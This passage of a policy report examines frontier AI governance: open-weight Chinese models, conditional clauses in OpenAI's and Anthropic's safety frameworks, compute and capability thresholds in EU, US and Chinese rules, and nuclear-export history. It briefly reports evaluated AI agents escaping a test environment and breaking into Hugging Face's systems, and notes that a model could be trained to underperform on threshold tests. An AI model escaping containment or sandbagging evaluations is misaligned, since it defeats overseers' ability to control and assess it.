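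Supporters also say open models help defenders. When AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

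Both can be right about different organisations. Hugging Face is an AI company with engineers who could start using a new model in an emergency. Most organisations that attackers target are more like the hospital. GLM-5.3's success in turning Firefox's security fixes into attacks before users received the updates also supports Papadatos's side, because it exploited this difference in speed.

These benefits are much the same whether a model is three months or a year behind the leaders, at least for users who don't need the latest abilities. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose that developers decide model by model, publishing weights when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks and restricting access otherwise. It is hard to agree on what evidence is enough, particularly when the developer making the decision gains customers by publishing.

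### How Beijing weighs openness against control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a full endorsement of open weights, but Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, disagrees. In the second of his four views on AI, Xi called for awareness of risk and for secure and controllable AI. He ended the speech with a call to "improve measures to guard against loss of control". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

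China has practical reasons to favour open models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the country had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. When companies with few chips publish their weights, they don't have to serve every user themselves. Publishing also lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to run them. Inside China, the government, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

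Some in the industry think the risk to China is small. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten national security, and that the one rival with enough, the United States, already has better models. That may be true of large campaigns, but a single attack needs far less computing power. AISI estimates that an attempt on a small company network with GLM-5.2 costs $46, so $10,000 would pay for more than 200 attempts.

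Chinese legal scholars have begun to propose limits. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of regulation. Developers of basic, general-purpose models would only have to file with a regulator. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls. Developers would in principle not publish technology that bears on national security, or would publish it only within strict limits. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public, but Cheung and Wang found that these ideas had not yet appeared in legislation.

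Such a system would take the decision to withhold a model away from the developer, which nothing in the Seoul commitments does. Webster points out that Beijing can already block releases, so it evidently considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change that judgment, because the state monitors its internet closely and developers build political limits into their models. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

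Another scholar, Huang Li, has proposed banning the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, that rule would cover both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

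## Do developers outside the pledges weaken the promises of those inside?

A developer that has promised nothing can still affect how carefully other companies treat their models. Some signatories of the Seoul commitments now make promises that they may relax if competitors do not take similar precautions.

Suppose company A has promised not to release a new model until it has built filters that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Company B has made no promises and releases an equally capable model without filters. A now loses customers by waiting, and its delay prevents fewer attacks because attackers can use B's model. If A's promise is conditional on what competitors do, A can release its model without the filters and still keep its word. Company C, whose promise depends on what A does, may then do the same.

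### What the clauses allow

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

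OpenAI makes all these judgments itself. The more dangerous the competitor's model is, the easier it also is to satisfy the limit on overall risk, because dropping a safeguard adds little risk if attackers already have an alternative. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 looks like a possible trigger for the clause, given how easily Anthropic's testers got past its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

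Anthropic has changed its position more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic explains its reasons by describing a "collective action problem": if one developer pauses and others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research.

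The table summarises the appendix. The last row is a case it leaves open.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors at or near that level can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
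| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind, and its safety measures are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

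Newer developers matter most in the situation in the last row. Anthropic does not define "soon". Several Chinese developers trail the leaders by two to eight months, so they would count as competitors if "soon" means within a year, but perhaps not if it means within a month. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about every competitor at that level, so even a careful developer could keep the promise in the second row from taking effect if it discloses very little.

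OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about competitors in opposite ways. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it has confirmed that a competitor's conduct has changed the risks, whereas Anthropic has to delay only once it has evidence that competitors are far behind or are taking strong precautions.

Anthropic has to publish more than OpenAI if it relies on competitors' conduct. It issues a Risk Report, with some redactions, every three to six months. If it decides that industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose risks anyway, the report must compare competitors' abilities and safeguards with Anthropic's and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also cover the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the chief executive, the board and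 the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report.

Some of Anthropic's plans do not depend on competitors. It says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause in cases the appendix does not cover. Outsiders can even be a reason for stricter measures. Anthropic recommends that companies protect their model weights against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime.

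Competitors can also affect a promise through the definition of a risk threshold. A company has to compare what people could do with and without its model, and the frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 use different baselines. Google DeepMind measures help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons against a world without generative AI. OpenAI measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. Neither baseline changes when a competitor releases a new model.

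Meta's thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a downloadable model already gave the same help, Meta could conclude that its own model was below the threshold. Its promise to stop development would then not apply, and Meta would not have to announce a change of policy. Google DeepMind's fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it determines only whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a company can still change what it does after that.

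### How one defection spreads

If every promise depends on all the others, one company that breaks its promise releases the rest. Suppose again that each company has a 0.95 probability of keeping its promise, this time as long as the others keep theirs, and that the companies' reasons for breaking their promises are independent. The probability that all the companies keep their promises is still 0.77 for 5 companies and 0.36 for 20 (0.95^20).

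On average, 19 of the 20 companies would keep unconditional promises of the same reliability. If the promises are fully conditional and every company uses its release, either all 20 promises hold or none does, so the average is only about seven.

The result also depends on who counts as a competitor. If only three near-equals count, the probability that all hold is 0.86. If all eleven developers that have come within about a year of the leaders count, it is 0.57. One unreliable company can lower the probability more than many reliable ones. With five companies at 0.95 and a sixth at 0.5, it is 0.39, almost as low as with 20 companies at 0.95. If a developer like DeepSeek is the sixth, the others' promises still depend on what it does, even if it is excluded from the list of signatories.

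The companies probably don't act independently, since they face many of the same investors, laws and customers. If all 20 always acted alike, the probability that all held to the norm would be 0.95, the same as for one company. A law that applied to all of them might make them act alike. A price war would too, but it would also lower each company's probability below 0.95.

The calculation describes the worst case, in which every company uses every exception in full. The real clauses are less fragile. OpenAI "may" adjust its requirements but doesn't have to, and it must remain more protective than the competitor.

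### The retreat from promises to pause

In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve safety frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta included both. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, all four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached red lines, some citing competitors. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks generally.

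These four companies also had the highest overall scores in the index, so the companies that retreated were those with the most developed promises. Their retreat is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models, which has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic has explained its change of approach well and at length, as the Seoul text requires, but its promise is now less firm.

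### Which competitors do the companies mean?

OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer" and Anthropic's to competitors in general, so neither singles out Chinese or open-weight developers. By its own account, Anthropic changed its policy to prepare for a situation that "has not yet arisen", in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections.

The dates only weakly support the idea that DeepSeek caused the retreat. OpenAI added its clause three months after R1 came out, which is consistent with this idea. But Anthropic's footnote about competitors dates from October 2024, three months before R1, and the company did not replace its general promise until February 2026, 13 months after R1.

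Rivalry among the Seoul signatories is at least as plausible a cause. Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest competitors. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework of xAI, another signatory, has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI would have had a reason to write its clause even if no Chinese developer had come near the frontier.

Companies may also have wanted more freedom for commercial reasons, whatever their competitors did about safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A company with that much to gain from continuing has a reason to avoid promising to stop.

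Some of the original promises may have been unworkable. Anthropic replaced fixed tests with broader arguments about safety in October 2024, before R1 was released. In 2026 it revised its threshold for automated research in both April and July, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". California's Senate Bill 53 may also have made developers more cautious, because it requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so an ambitious promise now carries a legal risk.

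Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations:

- If Chinese or open-weight developers are the cause, companies should name them when they use their clauses, and should restore their promises if those developers fall further behind.
- If American rivalry is the cause, changes should follow American competitors' releases, and a law covering all American developers should be enough to bring the promises back.
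- Commercial pressure should lead companies to drop expensive duties of every kind, including those that have nothing to do with competitors.
- If the promises were unworkable, companies should replace them with others that are just as demanding but easier to apply.

Anthropic gave up a firmer promise but added regular Risk Reports and a requirement for outside review in some cases. A company concerned only with costs would probably not have added these. But the new duties are less demanding than the old promise, because a company can publish a candid report about a dangerous model and still release the model.

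On this evidence, rivalry among American companies and unworkable promises explain the retreat better than Chinese competition does. China matters more when companies discuss a full pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that they would slow or pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Neither company offered to stop first, and neither proposal specified what would start or end a pause.

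### The 2026 calls to slow down

Employees of the leading companies described the same problem in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace, but does not ask any company to slow down before those tools exist. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reports that senior executives of competing companies signed.

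Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, each of which treats outsiders differently:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and called on governments to require it of the rest.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. This step leaves out Chinese developers.
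3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded quickly to the first step, saying "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Competition can therefore spread a safety measure as well as weaken one. Amodei calls this spread a race to the top. But a company gives up much less by giving evaluators access than by delaying a model, so Altman's reply shows little about whether OpenAI would match a delay.

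*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Like the 2023 White House pledges, the accord covers a short list of companies and places no new limits on other developers.

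In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary promises towards law, which could bind American developers whether or not they agreed. He proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with limits on using AI to improve AI and on how fast the frontier as a whole advances. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. For China, he proposed both safety talks and export controls.

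Anthropic also decided on its own to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less a company will do when its competitors don't have to do the same. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the company for a short delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

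If Chinese developers did not take part in such a slowdown, the time gained before they caught up would equal their original lag, however much the leaders slowed. Suppose the leaders halve their pace while a rival six months behind continues at full speed. After a year, the leaders have made six months' worth of normal progress and the rival has made twelve, so they are level. The leaders reach that point six months later than they otherwise would have. If they stop completely, the rival draws level after six months, so the delay is again six months.

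Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If only democratic countries slowed down, they would therefore probably lose their lead before they gained that much time. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on American methods and model outputs, because they would then slow down as well. The leading developers' unreleased models also give them some extra time.

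Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports three bills to tighten export controls. This answer is reasonable for delays of two or three months. For longer delays, the controls would have to widen the US lead considerably, or China would have to slow down too.

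### The objection that pacing protects incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. On this view, the leading companies want rules that they can easily afford and newcomers cannot. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, but 20 per cent if it were $100 million.

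Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan generally had a cool reception outside Anthropic. Karpf had objected to Amodei's role in September from the opposite direction. He agrees that competition without rules is dangerous, but he doubts that the AI industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

The plan's parts affect incumbents differently. Audits probably burden small companies more than large ones. A wait before using a new model to build the next one would slow the leaders most, because they have the strongest models and would gain the most from using them immediately. Tighter export controls would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce chipmakers' sales. Parekh writes that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei about China and open-source AI all year. Anthropic's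 interest in the outcome is a good reason to examine each measure separately, but it does not show that any of them would fail to reduce risk.

According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Anthropic's policy likewise recommends choosing which developers must submit safety analyses so that small ones aren't burdened unnecessarily. Such an exemption answers much of Sacks's objection, but it leaves a gap in the rules. As training gets cheaper, a company could stay small enough to be exempt and still build a model with abilities that were dangerous enough to restrict when leading companies first reached them.

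## Can a rule find the developers it should cover without naming them?

A rule can only partly identify the developers it should cover without naming them, judging by the four main attempts so far: laws in the EU, California and New York, and a draft in China. Only the EU law is likely to place its heavier duties on the developer of a strong Chinese model such as Kimi K3. Most newer developers probably fall below the thresholds in the American laws, and the Chinese draft would let through most of what it covers.

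All four use criteria because a list of names goes out of date, as the Seoul list did within eight months. A criterion covers new developers as soon as they meet it, without anyone having to invite them.

### The EU, California and New York

The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes it for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and protect the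 models against theft and attack.

A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Models with systemic risk do not get this exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence that restricts who may use a model, or for what, does not count as open-source, so Kimi K3's licence probably does not qualify.

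California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. All such developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no exemption for open-weight models.

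The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. The final version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, replaces the spending test with California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and drops the prohibition. It is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, and a new office in the state's financial regulator oversees developers.

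### China's draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the annex, under which exporting a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
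- a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Other entries in the draft identify technology by its training data or function. The draft bans exporting models trained on what China calls its core data. It also bans exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restricts exporting technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to Xie and Huang (2026), in Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue*.

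The draft regulates open release lightly. Technology that is already public is outside its scope. A new open-weight release needs a license but qualifies for automatic licensing, which the ministry says will be close to immediate. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that selling access to a model over the internet does not count as exporting it, but installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad does. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but the published terms do not require a model to pass a safety test before its developer exports it.

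Comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. One part, registration, already applies under Announcement No. 48 (2026) of the two ministries. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting a listed technology and state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek had registered too.

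Developers must report themselves to Beijing before they release a model, and the hosts at Seoul had no such reports. The requirement has evidently not stopped open releases, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the duty to register began.

### Who is caught and who escapes

The table applies these tests to two models and one company. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025.

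| Case | EU | California and New York | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Below 10^25 FLOP, at about 3.3 × 10^24 | Below 10^26 | Below the size limits, and already public |
| Kimi K3 | Probably above 10^25; exact compute unknown | Probably below 10^26 | Above 2 trillion parameters, but already public |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 probably below 10^25; later models unknown | Too little revenue for the heavier duties; probably also below 10^26 | GLM-5 below the size limits; later models might qualify by rank |

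V3 is below the EU's threshold by a factor of three and California's by a factor of 30. The Commission could still designate it, though V3 is now too old to be an obvious candidate.

Moonshot does not appear to have disclosed how much compute it used to train Kimi K3, but the model's size allows a rough estimate. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it uses the same share of them for each token as V3 does (37 billion out of 671 billion), about 154 billion are active. At six operations per active parameter per token, K3 would pass the EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP after 11 trillion tokens, fewer than the 14.8 trillion V3 was trained on. It would pass California's limit of 10^26 after 108 trillion. So K3 very likely exceeds the EU's limit but probably does not exceed California's, unless Moonshot used a great deal of compute on reinforcement learning, which this estimate omits. Anyone who downloads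 the weights can find the true number of active parameters, but only Moonshot knows how much text it used for training.

Z.ai reports that GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or two-thirds of the EU's limit, and later training may have added to that. Even if a later model passes 10^26 FLOP, California's heavier duties wouldn't apply at Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which is about a fifth of the required amount. Yet Z.ai made GLM-5.3, the model that turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks.

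K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both meet the parameter test in China's draft, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). But K3's weights had been public since July, so the draft would not restrict it. The draft names no models, and the ministry has not said which ones it expects the draft to cover.

### Why compute is becoming a poor guide

Governments chose compute because developers can calculate it before training begins, by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run. Large runs are also hard to hide. At the speed achieved in V3's training, 10,000 H800 chips would take nearly a year to perform 10^26 operations and about five weeks to perform 10^25.

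In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that the news is bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

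That distinction matters in California. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26, it is a frontier developer with high revenue and must publish a safety framework. But the duty to report on each new model applies only to models above that threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a model at 9 × 10^25 that is better than a rival's at 2 × 10^26, and only the rival's release would require a report. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another developer might not.

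The underlying problem is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that matching the ability of a model trained with that much compute would take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. A threshold that low would cover V3, but also many models that nobody considers dangerous. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Regulators can keep the threshold and miss efficient developers, or lower it and cover many more companies.

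The European Commission may amend the EU's compute threshold, and from 2027 California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a threshold remains a reasonable way to find the biggest spenders, though it is much worse at finding developers that follow them at lower cost.

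Compute rules also have trouble with models built on other models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as a new developer responsible for the result only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. Turning V3 into R1 took about 5 per cent as many GPU hours as training V3, so a different company that had done it would have been far below that threshold. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, raises a similar problem. California's law counts the compute used in the developer's own training but does not mention the compute used to train the stronger model.

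China's parameter test is easier to check, at least when the weights are public, but it is a poor substitute. A developer can avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The total is also a weak guide to how much computation mixture-of-experts models like V3 do. If K3 activates the same share of its parameters as V3, it does less than half as much arithmetic per token as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, despite having seven times as many parameters.

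### Measuring capability instead

A rule could be based directly on what models can do, as the EU's definition is in principle. China's top-ten test is the simplest version, because others already publish the rankings. But a developer can't reliably know its rank before it finishes training, and the rank depends on who compiles the list. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, lost nine points when Artificial Analysis revised its index. If every model counts separately, a few developers can also take many of the places, as Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five on that index.

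A ranking also suits trade policy better than safety. A top ten includes only ten models, no matter how many can break into a company's network. China's commerce ministry plans to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (CCTV News, 2026). That makes sense for protecting a technological lead, but older models can still be dangerous.

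A fixed test of a dangerous ability avoids this. A law might cover every model that can complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. It would then cover more developers as the ability spreads. Someone with expertise has to run the test, most likely a government institute such as AISI or CAISI, and has to run it before release if the developer plans to publish the weights. The developer must therefore give the testers early access to the model, which AISI had trouble getting even from companies that had agreed to provide it.

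Such tests can also miss a capability that a model has. If Kimi K3's true success rate at this attack is the one in ten it achieved in July, an evaluator who makes five attempts has a 59 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.9^5). A developer that wants to stay below the threshold could also train the model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test, or submit it without the tools that make it effective. Private tests and more attempts reduce these risks but cost more.

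Pretraining loss, a newer idea, measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. In November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published his company's figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt common limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so it corrects the main fault of a compute threshold. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures but described drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a developer could make a model much better at cyberattacks without approaching the limit. Developers also measure loss themselves, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, notes that the leading laboratories have long treated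 their loss curves as among their most sensitive secrets.

### Counting money or users

Money is easier to measure than ability, since companies keep accounts and auditors check them. New York's original threshold of $100 million in compute spending would have bought 50 million GPU hours at DeepSeek's assumed price, 18 times what training V3 took. A spending test therefore has the same weakness as a compute test, and it also leads to arguments about whether to count failed runs, research and chips the company already owned.

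Revenue is the hardest of these criteria to fake, particularly for a listed company, and California closes one loophole by counting affiliates' revenue. But revenue measures how well a company sells its models, not what they can do. The figure is also from the previous year, so a developer that earned nothing last year has none of the heavier duties this year, whatever it releases. A state-funded laboratory might never earn the $500 million that would trigger those duties.

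The number of users is a useful criterion for harms that grow with an audience, such as addictive design or biased advice. The EU Act presumes that a model has a high impact on its market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it, and the Commission can take this into account when it designates a model. Nobody can count the people running downloaded copies, though a developer can count the accounts on its own service. The number of users hardly matters for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because one user may be enough.

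Capability is the right measure for severe risks, but compute is still useful as an early signal because regulators can apply it before a model exists. The EU comes closest to combining the two. But developers calculate and report their own compute, and if a model falls under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the EU relies on the Commission to notice it. Revenue is better suited to deciding how much paperwork a company can handle than whether its model needs testing.

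### The EU's code, and those who did not sign

The EU has also tried to combine a criterion with voluntary promises. In July 2025 it published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it write a safety framework much like the one in the Seoul commitments, but they send it to the EU's AI Office and have to publish a summary only where this helps to reduce risk.

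The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list, and none appears to have joined since.

The Act still binds a company that refuses to sign the code, which is the main difference from Seoul. It applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that does not sign has to show another way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, €15 million would be around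 a sixth of its 2025 revenue.

A developer can avoid some of this by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. Under the guidelines, responsibility then passes to whichever company builds the model into a product and sells it there. A developer with no office, staff or customers in Europe would also be hard to fine. The Commission's strongest power is to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. That would stop a service that Moonshot or Z.ai sells in Europe, but it wouldn't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

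## What happened to rules in other industries when new suppliers appeared?

In at least two industries, rules that began with a few suppliers came to cover nearly all suppliers. Governments extended controls on nuclear exports and on ozone-destroying CFCs to newcomers, which would have lost trade or money by staying out. Voluntary schemes among makers of synthetic DNA and industrial chemicals also gained members, but companies had little to lose by staying out, or by joining and then doing nothing.

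### Nuclear exports

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it had built with Canadian and American technology supplied for peaceful use. The United States then invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. The seven became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The State Department kept the group small to improve its chances of success, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on government archives.

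Seven governments still disagreed on the main issue, which was whether to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Several wanted this condition, but France would accept inspection only of what it sold. In 1978 the group, by then 15 governments, published guidelines without the stricter condition. It held no full meeting between September 1977 and March 1991.

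Pakistan built its uranium centrifuges during those years, largely with ordinary industrial parts that the guidelines did not cover. Britain noticed as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which feed electric motors current at a chosen frequency. Because there were no meetings where Britain could raise the matter, it had to approach other supplier countries separately. One member out of seven was enough to block the rest, even though Olson's theory predicts that small groups cooperate more easily.

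The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme revived the group in 1991. France, by then ready to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), dropped its objection. The treaty requires all members except five nuclear powers to give up nuclear weapons. In 1992 the group adopted the inspection condition and a list of controlled industrial goods.

Meanwhile, the number of suppliers had been growing. In *Emerging Nuclear Suppliers*, Potter listed the twelve countries that people most often named as newcomers in 1987. Seven of them are among the 48 governments on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page. An eighth was Yugoslavia, and Serbia, which was part of it, is also on the page. The other four, India, Israel, Pakistan and Taiwan, are still outside the group.

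China was the most important newcomer, and bringing it in took nine years. *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)* (Wolf, 2004), testimony by the American official responsible for non-proliferation, recounts that the United States had negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement with China in 1985, but exports could not begin until the president certified that China met certain conditions. In 1995 American negotiators offered to put the agreement into effect if China took several steps, including joining either the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the less demanding Zangger Committee.

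China chose the Zangger Committee over the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it was building a reactor in Pakistan, which did not accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. It joined the committee in 1997. An American negotiator pointed out that the IAEA had already translated the Suppliers Group's list of controlled industrial goods into Chinese, and in 1998 China issued its own list, which matched the group's "right down to the indentations". China then asked repeatedly how the group treated existing contracts. After learning that members could complete them, it applied to join in January 2004.

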